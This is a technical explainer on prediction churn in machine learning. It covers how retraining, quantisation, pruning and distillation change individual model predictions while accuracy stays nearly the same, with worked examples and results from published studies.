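On the small CIFAR images, churn is close to the error rate. On ImageNet and in the fine-tuned language model, churn is between a third and two thirds of the error rate. Fine-tuned models share most of their starting weights, which may lead them to make the same mistakes. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues found that churn stayed close to the error rate in most cases for pretrained image networks too.

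### Why churn can equal error

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Training runs are calibrated in the same sense if, among all the inputs that a share q of runs assigns to a class, a share q belongs to that class. For example, of all the pictures that 80% of runs label "cat", 80% should be cats.

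With two classes, A and B, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Take all the inputs for which a share q of runs predicts A. Two runs picked at random disagree if one says A and the other says B, which can happen in two ways:

expected disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

By calibration, a share q of these inputs belongs to A, and a share 1 − q of runs gets those wrong. The remaining 1 − q belong to B, and a share q of runs gets those wrong:

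expected error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

At q = 0.8, both are 32%. The two are also equal at every other value of q, so they are equal over the whole set of inputs. Jiang and colleagues proved this for any number of classes.

The equality applies to averages over many inputs. In the example, two runs have a 32% chance of disagreeing on any input, but a run has a 20% chance of being wrong on an input from A and an 80% chance on an input from B. Nakkiran and Bansal found this kind of imbalance in real networks, where runs disagreed more often than they erred on some inputs and less often on others.

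Calibration also helps explain why runs that disagree so much have such similar accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Jordan found that errors on different pictures were nearly independent, so knowing whether a run got one picture wrong barely helped predict whether it got another wrong. For instance, 36.2% of runs labelled one picture correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

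Each prediction therefore behaves like a separate toss of a biased coin, and the tosses largely cancel out over a big test set. For an input on which a share q of runs predicts A, the variance of a single toss is q(1 − q), whichever class is correct. With calibrated runs, this averages half the error rate, so for a test set of n inputs

variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n).

With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test inputs, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 0.22 percentage points. Two runs would typically differ in accuracy by about 0.3 points while disagreeing on about 1,000 inputs. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways, and it predicted the measured variation almost exactly.

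Picking a lucky seed therefore hardly helps. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the runs' accuracy on an unlimited supply of new pictures would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. Runs do differ in quality when training is unstable, as with fine-tuned BERT-large models, which differed by an estimated 2.08 points. Real differences also grew when the test pictures were of a different kind from the training pictures, such as sketches instead of photographs.

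### Where calibration fails

The proof that runs disagree as often as they err assumes that the runs are calibrated. Suppose again that 80% of runs predict A, but only 60% of the inputs belong to A. Disagreement is still 32%, because it depends only on the predictions, but the expected error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 44%. The runs agree with each other more often than they are correct, as they did on ImageNet.

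Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration tends to fail where it matters most, on inputs that networks disagree about and on data that differ more from the training data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet images of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

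They also point out that using calibration to estimate error without labels is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this in the final version of their paper. They had proved that the gap between churn and error cannot exceed a measure of miscalibration, but this limit is loose. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, it ranged from about 4 to 10 percentage points, while the actual gaps were 1 to 3 points.

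In Kirsch and Gal's tests, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even as calibration got worse. The link between churn and error is therefore a useful regularity for some networks, but calibration doesn't fully explain it.

### Errors without churn

Removing all randomness from training eliminates run-to-run churn, though not errors, as in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' fully controlled CPU runs. But even a one-bit change to a starting weight can bring the churn back, and a real update changes much more than that.

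Churn can also fall for a better reason, which is that models can agree even on inputs that don't determine the label. Some errors on these inputs are unavoidable. If 80% of applicants with identical records repay their loans, even the best classifier will be wrong about 20% of them, but it can predict repayment every time. The table shows inputs of this kind, where the correct class is A 80% of the time.

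| Share of runs that predict A | Expected error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 95% | 23% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% |

The calibrated runs in the top row have 12 percentage points of avoidable error because they disagree. If all of them predicted A, both the avoidable error and the churn would fall to zero. But agreement reduces error only if the majority is right. If A were correct just 40% of the time, increasing the share of runs that predict A from 80% to 100% would raise the error from 56% to 60%.

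In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) proves that, with two classes, if the most common prediction is the best one for every input, disagreement between models trained on separate samples is at least as large as their avoidable error. Under the same condition, disagreement must also be small when avoidable error is small, unless many labels are close to a coin toss. The unavoidable part of the error causes no disagreement.

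He tested this on artificial data with labels so noisy that no classifier could have an error rate below 15%. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, including any noise in it, so its predictions vary much as the labels do. It was wrong on 27% of new inputs, and two versions trained on separate samples disagreed on 30%. A random forest smooths out this noise by averaging. It was wrong on 15.4%, and two versions disagreed on only 1.4%.

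Training the nearest-neighbour classifier involves no random choices, so retraining it on the same data gives zero churn. Retraining it on a new sample would change nearly a third of its predictions, but a team that measured only run-to-run churn would miss this.

### Lower churn means more shared mistakes

If two models keep the same accuracy but disagree less, they must make more of the same mistakes. Suppose two models for a two-class task each have an error rate e. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so half of the disagreements are errors by each model. The rest of each model's errors are shared:

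share of inputs both get wrong = e − churn/2.

| Churn between two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 0% | 10% |

The top row shows what to expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives the usual formula for this case: two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of inputs. Two models that are each 90% accurate would therefore agree on 82% of inputs. The paper also warns that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" depend on the baseline and on the choice of models and questions.

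This baseline treats every input as equally hard. Suppose instead that 80% of inputs are so easy that every run gets them right, and that runs guess independently at random on the other 20%. Each run is still wrong on 10% of inputs, but two runs now disagree on 10% and are both wrong on 5%. Runs can therefore share many mistakes simply because some inputs are hard.

Models from different developers also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one collection of questions, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the developers have announced no direct link between the two models. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes.

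A team replacing a model often wants the new one to make the same mistakes, since users may have learned to work around them. Shared mistakes are a drawback for anyone who uses one model to check another, because the second model will miss many of the first one's errors.

### The set of equally good models

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the set of models with nearly the best performance the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set includes every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point, of a reference model's error.

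*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone denied a loan because of one model's prediction may question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

A common measure of disagreement in a Rashomon set is ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two of the set's models disagree. Ambiguity can be much higher than churn, which compares only two models, because each added model can disagree with the others on more inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured ambiguity of up to about 50% among models with similar accuracy. It also found that a larger Rashomon set does not necessarily have higher ambiguity.

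Prastalo and Jablonka point out that research on Rashomon sets normally keeps the training data fixed, whereas updates often change it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether changing the data flips predictions on the same inputs that models trained on fixed data disagree about. They trained neural networks repeatedly on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages, and recorded the test inputs on which the networks disagreed. They then simulated a large update, from half of the training data to all of it, and a small one, from 95% to all of it. The last two columns show how many of the inputs with flipped predictions were ones on which the original networks had disagreed.

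| Dataset | Ambiguity | Churn, large update | Churn, small update | Flips already in conflict, large update | Flips already in conflict, small update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 58% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 47% | 85% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 68% | 78% |

If the flips had fallen at random, only 2% to 5% of them would have been on inputs already in conflict. Much of the churn therefore comes from inputs for which the original data did not determine the prediction. The 68% figure for mortgages looks too high, because if 2.1% of inputs are in conflict and 4.2% flip, at most half of the flips can be on inputs in conflict. The figures may come from different runs, but even half would be far more than expected by chance.

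A second type of network, designed to better estimate its own uncertainty, had an overlap of 44% to 67% for large updates and 81% to 91% for small ones. But it was no more stable than the standard networks. Its ambiguity was 10% to 14%, roughly two to seven times theirs, depending on the dataset.

A Rashomon set may contain a new model that is both accurate and close to the old one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues proved that replacing one randomly trained model with another from the same procedure does not change the expected churn against a third model. To get a close model, a team would therefore have to compare candidates with the old model or train the new one to stay close to it.

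### Disagreement and the gain from averaging

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) relates disagreement between models to how much more accurate the models could become. It studies models that predict a number, such as a price or a probability, and measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions.

Their starting point is an identity about the average of two models. For one input, let a and b be the two models' errors, meaning prediction minus true value. The average prediction has the error (a + b)/2. Multiplying out the squares gives

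(a − b)² = 2a² + 2b² − (a + b)² = 2 × [a² + b² − 2 × ((a + b)/2)²].

The true value cancels out of a − b, so the left side is the squared difference between the predictions. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

disagreement = 2 × (squared error of model 1 + squared error of model 2 − 2 × squared error of their average).

Suppose the models predict 0.2 and 0.6 and the true value is 1. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16. The average prediction is 0.4, with a squared error of 0.36. The formula gives 2 × (0.64 + 0.16 − 0.72) = 0.16, which is the square of the difference between 0.2 and 0.6.

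Two models can therefore disagree only as much as averaging them would reduce the error, whether or not anyone builds the average. If averaging would barely reduce the error, the models' predictions must already be close, even if both models are inaccurate.

Eaton and colleagues apply the identity to stacking, a method that trains k models separately and then finds the weighted sum of their predictions with the lowest squared error. Suppose two teams each stack k models of their own. Pooling all 2k models and finding the best weighted sum would give an error at least as low as averaging the two teams' results, because that average is itself a weighted sum of the 2k models. If R(k) is the expected squared error from stacking k models, it follows that

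expected disagreement ≤ 4 × [R(k) − R(2k)].

If doubling the number of models from 10 to 20 lowered the squared error from 0.105 to 0.100, the expected disagreement between two stacks of 10 would be at most four times that drop, or 0.02, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.14 between predictions. A team can estimate both errors on held-out data and keep doubling the number of models until the gain is small. Eaton and colleagues proved that no factor smaller than 4 would work in every case.

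Similar bounds hold for regression trees and neural networks. Two neural networks can be combined into one network of twice the size that outputs their average, so the bound is based on a comparison with a network of that size. It assumes that training finds nearly the best possible network of a given size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. For gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small corrections, disagreement falls in inverse proportion to the number of corrections, as long as each one is nearly the best available.

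These results limit how far apart two models' predictions can be, but not how many labels change. If one model predicts 0.49 and the other 0.51, their labels differ at a threshold of 0.5 even though the squared difference is only 0.0004. If every input were this close to a tie, churn could be 100%.

To limit churn as well, a team needs to know how many inputs lie near the threshold. When one model's prediction is at least a distance t from the threshold, the label can flip only if the other model's prediction differs by at least t. The share of inputs with so large a difference cannot exceed the disagreement divided by t², so

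churn ≤ share of inputs within t of the threshold + disagreement / t².

With a disagreement of 0.001 and t = 0.1, at most 10% of all inputs can both fall outside the band from 0.4 to 0.6 and flip. If 30% of inputs fall inside that band, the formula guarantees only that churn is at most 40%.

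## Which answers change when a model is quantised or pruned?

Quantisation and pruning alter a model that is already trained, whereas retraining produces a new model whose weights may be quite different. A mildly compressed model stays close to the original, so its answers should change less than they would after retraining.

Most language models store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights to whole-number multiples of a step size. Suppose four weights are 0.70, 0.12, −0.31 and 0.04. In a 4-bit format with whole numbers from −7 to 7 and a step of 0.1, they become 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. If a fifth weight of 7.0 uses the same step, the step must grow to 1.0, and the four weights become 1, 0, 0 and 0.

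The number of weights that share a quantisation step can matter more than the number of bits per weight. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a small language model that picks one option from a list. At 4 bits, 76% of its decisions changed when each weight matrix had a single step, compared with 5.5% when each group of 32 weights had its own.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest ones, or removes entire layers. Developers may then train the network further to recover lost accuracy, in which case any flips reflect both the pruning and the extra training.

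### Stable accuracy, changed answers

Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression makes 50 of those answers wrong and corrects 50 of the other 250. Accuracy stays at 75%, but 10% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. If another 40 answers change from one wrong option to another, churn is 14%.

In the example, gains and losses balanced even though the original model had three times as many right answers as wrong ones. This happened because only 6.7% of the right answers became wrong, while 20% of the wrong ones became right.

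In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this near-balance in compressed language models and named the changes "flips". They count an answer as a flip only if it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They quantised chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with six schemes and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table shows the results for one 4-bit scheme on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

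| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Change in accuracy (points) | Changed between right and wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | −1.5 | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5% | −1.3 | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.2% | −0.8 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Yi 6B | 63.0% | −2.1 | 10.9% | 15.4% |
| Yi 34B | 74.9% | −1.6 | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The mildest scheme, which rounded only the weights and kept 8 bits, changed 0.3% to 1.4% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Another 8-bit scheme, which also rounded the intermediate values the model computes, changed 13.6% for the smallest Llama. Dutta and colleagues also pruned models by removing layers or individual weights. The number of changed answers rose steadily as they removed more, even while accuracy barely moved.

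They attribute the near-balance to confidence margins, which are smaller on average for wrong answers. In the 4-bit Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the wrong answers that changed became correct (calculated from the published figures), whereas picking at random among the three other options would give a third.

More answers can change when a model has to write out its reasoning. An 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ solved 69.5% of school mathematics problems, the same share as the original, but 12.4% of its results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Rounding differences between runs might have caused some of these changes even without quantisation, but Dutta and colleagues did not measure how many.

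### From moved probability to changed decisions

Published tests of compressed models often report how far the output probabilities moved, but not how many decisions changed. One measure of this movement is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and its compressed copy gives them 0.46, 0.48 and 0.06, the differences are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. Half their sum is 0.04, so 4% of the probability has moved from the first word to the other two.

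Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that average total variation is also a good estimate of the flip rate. She made 802 copies of 19 open models, altering them in nine ways that included rounding, pruning, layer removal and random noise. She ran each copy on the same text as its original and measured the flip rate as the share of positions where the most probable next token changed. The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore implies a flip rate of about 4%.

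A simplified case shows why the ratio can be close to one. Suppose a model chooses the more probable of two words, and its probability for the first is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Compression raises that probability by 0.04 for every input (ignoring the few already near 1). Total variation is 0.04, because the second word loses what the first gains. The choice flips only where the first word's probability was between 0.46 and 0.50, which is 4% of inputs.

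Real models differ from this simple case in two ways. Near-ties are more common, which raises the number of flips. But some of the probability moves between words that were never close to ranking first, which adds to total variation without causing flips. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel out, though this is not guaranteed. The strict mathematical limit allows several times as many flips as she observed.

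Compression reports more often give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is harder to convert into a flip rate. Within one model and type of text, the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the flips. The conversion factor also varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts, the copy with the lower divergence had more flips in 11% of pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation had more flips in 1%.

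The ratio of flips to total variation varies. It was about 1.00 on mathematics problems and 1.21 on ordinary prose. In a later test on three new models, the median was 0.91 for one of them on computer code. Copies with layers removed had about 6% fewer flips than other copies with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In Khan and Tiwari's tests, rounding Laya produced a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, but total variation was not a reliable guide to flips when layers were deleted. Deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of decisions on familiar kinds of data, while the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling all the model's scores by a single number reduced the gap to 3.6%. The deletion had probably changed Laya's overall level of confidence, which moves a lot of probability without changing which option comes first.

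Total variation and flips also have to be measured on the same choice to be comparable. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-bit version of Teuken-7B on two-option questions about everyday physics. Total variation was 0.56, but only 4.84% of answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. This doesn't contradict Felicio's result, because the paper measured total variation over every token that could follow the question but determined the answers by comparing the scores of the two complete options. Much of the probability could move between tokens that didn't affect that comparison.

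### Worse, or merely different?

How much compression changes a model's score depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong and what share of those switches are improvements. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues measured the two separately in *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026). If 100 answers out of 1,000 switch, the score stays the same when 50 of the switches are improvements and falls by 4 percentage points when 30 are.

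One study tested 28 quantised versions of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 41 of Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and following instructions. Across all versions, those whose output probabilities differed more from the original's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, tended to score lower (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the originals, the correlations with score were only 0.00 and −0.24. In these versions, greater divergence was still associated with more changed answers (0.94 and 0.55), but it was not reliably related to the share of changes that were improvements.

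Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-off for "closest" so that the correlation with the score would not be significant, which makes the result partly circular. But the correlations were similar (−0.07 and −0.23) when they instead selected every version that kept at least 99% of the original score. Correlations usually weaken when the range of scores is this narrow, and a moderate correlation could go undetected with so few versions. So divergence can reveal a badly damaged model, but there is no good evidence that it can identify the best of several nearly intact ones.

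Two pruned copies of a model can have similar flip rates but very different accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods that gave the same divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which selects weights by both their size and how large their inputs typically are, raised it by 4.8 points.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted the good and bad changes directly in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They quantised two Cloudflare models and compared them with the 16-bit originals on 31,275 questions. Like Laya, both models choose from a fixed list of options.

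| Model and format | Changed | Got worse | Got better | Wrong to wrong | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 9B, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
| 27B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 27B, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

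Quantising the 27B model to the Q4_K_M format made 436 correct answers wrong and 430 wrong answers correct, a net loss of six. In the NVFP4 format, which also rounds intermediate values, about 60% of the changes between right and wrong were from right to wrong.

### How many flips would have happened anyway?

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2 and measured the share of questions that both the original and the quantised model answered correctly. The highest share was 68.2%, for Mistral-7B on school science questions. The paper treats the remaining 31.8% as the flip rate, which is too high because it includes questions that both models got wrong.

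Subtracting the share of answers that both models got right from each model's accuracy gives the shares that changed between right and wrong. For Mistral at 6 bits, 80.8 − 68.2 = 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 71.0 − 68.2 = 2.8% went from wrong to right, a total of 15.4%. The table gives totals calculated the same way for two of the models.

| Bits | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
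| 8 | 22.3% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 22.4% | 15.4% |
| 4 (Q4_K) | 21.5% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Nearly all the change appears between the original and the 8-bit version, and going from 8 bits to 4 adds almost nothing. The other experiments found the opposite. The 8-bit version of a third model, Vicuna-7B, scored 10.5 points higher than its original. Rababah and colleagues probably tested the originals with different software or settings, in which case most of these flips were not caused by quantisation. The rise between 4 bits and 2 is more credible.

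Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many flips such differences can cause. Using 2,400 questions, they separately changed the engine (the program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or vLLM), the batch size, and the code for one type of layer. They also tested restarting the server with nothing else changed. They used the resulting flips as a noise floor and compared the effects of quantisation within a single engine against it.

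| What changed | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Code for one layer type | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
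| 16-bit to 4-bit, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Quantising to 4 bits caused far more flips than any change that left the weights alone. Quantising to 8 bits caused fewer, closer to the number that occur when the weights stay the same. The smallest 8-bit effect, 21 flips, is still a real effect of quantisation, because it was measured in llama.cpp, where a restart changed no answers. Restarting the 4-bit server, which used a different engine, caused 20 flips, so the right baseline is a repeat run of the same model in the same engine.

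One repeat may not be enough to show how much a quantised model's answers vary between runs. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's 4-bit server a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. Each run differed from the 16-bit original on 137 to 139 questions, so restarting the server changed which answers flipped but hardly affected how many.

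Subtracting the floor from the total doesn't isolate the effect of quantisation either, because one change can undo another. For the 9B model, comparing the 8-bit version with the 16-bit original gave 51 flips when both ran in vLLM, but only 47 when the original ran in a different engine.

The measurements come from one computer and two related models, and the floor can be lower elsewhere. Khan and Tiwari found no flips in 2,294 decisions when they changed the batch size or the input order for the uncompressed Laya.

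### Close calls, hard inputs and rare classes

Quantisation mostly flips answers where the original model's top choices were close in probability, as expected from the margin argument. In the 9B model that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the 16-bit version gave its first choice a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for all the flips in the 8-bit Q8_0 format and 86% of the flips in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. NVFP4 still changed a few answers in which the model had been at least 90% confident, 11 of 18,125 for the 9B model and 28 of 19,233 for the 27B model.

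*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this pattern into a formula for reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can train other models to prefer the better ones. If quantisation adds random noise of typical size σ to the gap m between two scores, then

chance of a flip = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The chance is 50% for a tie, 16% when the gap equals σ and 2.3% when it is twice σ. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 89% to 100% of flips had a gap below 2σ. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips in every case.

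Systems that verify a speaker's identity show the same pattern. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that 2-bit quantisation introduced errors in 24% of one network's decisions when the original score was within 0.01 of the threshold. In a larger network, the error rate was 22% for scores within 0.01 of the threshold and less than 0.01% for scores over 0.1 away.

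When quantisation changes a close call, the model usually switches to its second choice, so most of the resulting mistakes should be ones it was already prone to. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in language models that use software tools. Only 0.18% of the failures after quantisation were of a new kind. Gemma-4, which already tended to invent nonexistent tools, did so more often.

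Answers to unfamiliar inputs are also more likely to change. Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit version of Laya changed 4.3% of decisions on the kinds of data Laya was trained for, and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The original model did little better than chance on the benchmark questions, so many of its answers there probably scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

The idea that compression harms unusual cases goes back to Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained groups of 30 image classifiers, with and without pruning, and compared each group's most common prediction for each image. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common prediction for 10.3% of the test images. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of those images correctly.

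People found these images harder too. Eighty-five volunteers examined 1,230 images, about half of them affected by pruning. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Labelling the image required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Blurred or otherwise corrupted images were about equally common in both groups.

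However, the design overstates the effect of mild compression, because Hooker and colleagues trained new networks for each method. Rounding the weights to 16 bits appeared to change the most common prediction for 2,019 of the 50,000 images, more than the 1,819 for pruning 30% of the weights. Most of those changes probably came from training separate groups of networks. The tests for harm to particular classes have a similar problem, since about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance at the 5% significance level, and 58 did after 16-bit rounding. The 637 classes affected by 90% pruning are far too many to be due to chance.

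Later work supports the link with difficulty more clearly than the link with rarity. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) applied eight pruning methods to two types of language model and again compared groups of 30. The affected texts were longer and had more difficult words, and the models were less accurate on them even before pruning. But in the two datasets with many topics, the number of affected texts in each topic was roughly proportional to the topic's size, except in the most common topics.

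In medical images, rarity does seem to matter. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare diseases than for common ones, across several datasets, network designs and pruning methods. It suggests that networks learn fewer redundant cues for rare diseases, so pruning is more likely to remove a cue that correct predictions depend on. The two results are compatible if rarity matters mainly when it lowers a model's confidence. A rare topic with distinctive vocabulary may be easy to recognise, while a rare disease that resembles a common one is likely to be classified with low confidence.

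## How closely does a distilled model follow its teacher?

Unlike quantisation and pruning, distillation usually trains a separate, often smaller network, so the student is both retrained and compressed. Only the training objective, and sometimes a shared starting point, keeps its predictions close to the teacher's.

### How distillation works

A classifier computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In distillation, developers often divide the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before this conversion. Suppose the teacher gives a picture scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. At T = 1, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 4, they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The ranking stays the same, but the less likely classes get more weight, so the student can also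 learn that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck.

The student then processes the same picture, and the training program adjusts its weights to lower a loss. In the standard version, described in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the loss combines the true label with the teacher's softened probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × T² × divergence.

The label loss is high when the student gives the true class a low probability. The divergence term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and α sets the teacher's weight in the total loss. Many versions include the factor T² because raising the temperature would otherwise weaken the teacher's influence.

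Unless α is 1, a student that copies the teacher exactly does not minimize the loss. Suppose α = 0.7 and T = 1, and the teacher gives a wrong class 60% probability and the right class 40%. The loss on this example is lowest when the student gives the right class 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, so the student predicts the right class instead of the wrong one. Mixing in the labels therefore corrects some of the teacher's narrow mistakes on the training data, but these corrections add some churn.

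Developers also choose the training inputs. When α = 1, the student needs no labels, so developers can use unlabelled or artificial examples as well as the teacher's training data. A student language model can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or it can train on text the teacher generated. The second method works even when developers can see only the teacher's text, but that text contains much less information than the full probabilities.

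### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers call a student's agreement with its teacher fidelity. Measured on predicted classes, fidelity is 100% minus the churn between the two models. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed that a student can be as accurate as its teacher yet predict a different class for many images. They distilled a 50-layer ImageNet network into another of the same design, training the student only on the teacher's probabilities. The student was right on 75.3% of the test images and the teacher on 74.8%, but they agreed on only 85.5%.

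The 14.5% churn between student and teacher is close to the 15.2% that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured between ordinary retrainings of a 50-layer network. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that distillation brought the student's predictions little closer to the teacher's than ordinary retraining would have.

Students are often more accurate than their teachers, which means they don't match them perfectly. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled models that identify which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. All five small students outperformed the weakest teacher, which had about ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the true labels helped the students, while the teacher's softer targets discouraged overconfidence.

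Whether closer copying improves accuracy depends on how much more the teacher has learned than the student could learn without it. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-100 network into an identical one, adding artificial training images raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on less data than their teachers. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, accuracy was 35.4% when the student learned from labels and 60.8% when it learned from the teacher. With all the data, learning from the teacher added only 2.1 percentage points. Across dataset sizes, the students with the largest gains in agreement over label-trained students also had the largest gains in accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%.

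### How much agreement does distillation add?

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret alone, because accurate models agree on many inputs even if neither was trained to copy the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. Judged by fidelity, the 75% model would look like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model would, even though neither was trained to copy it.

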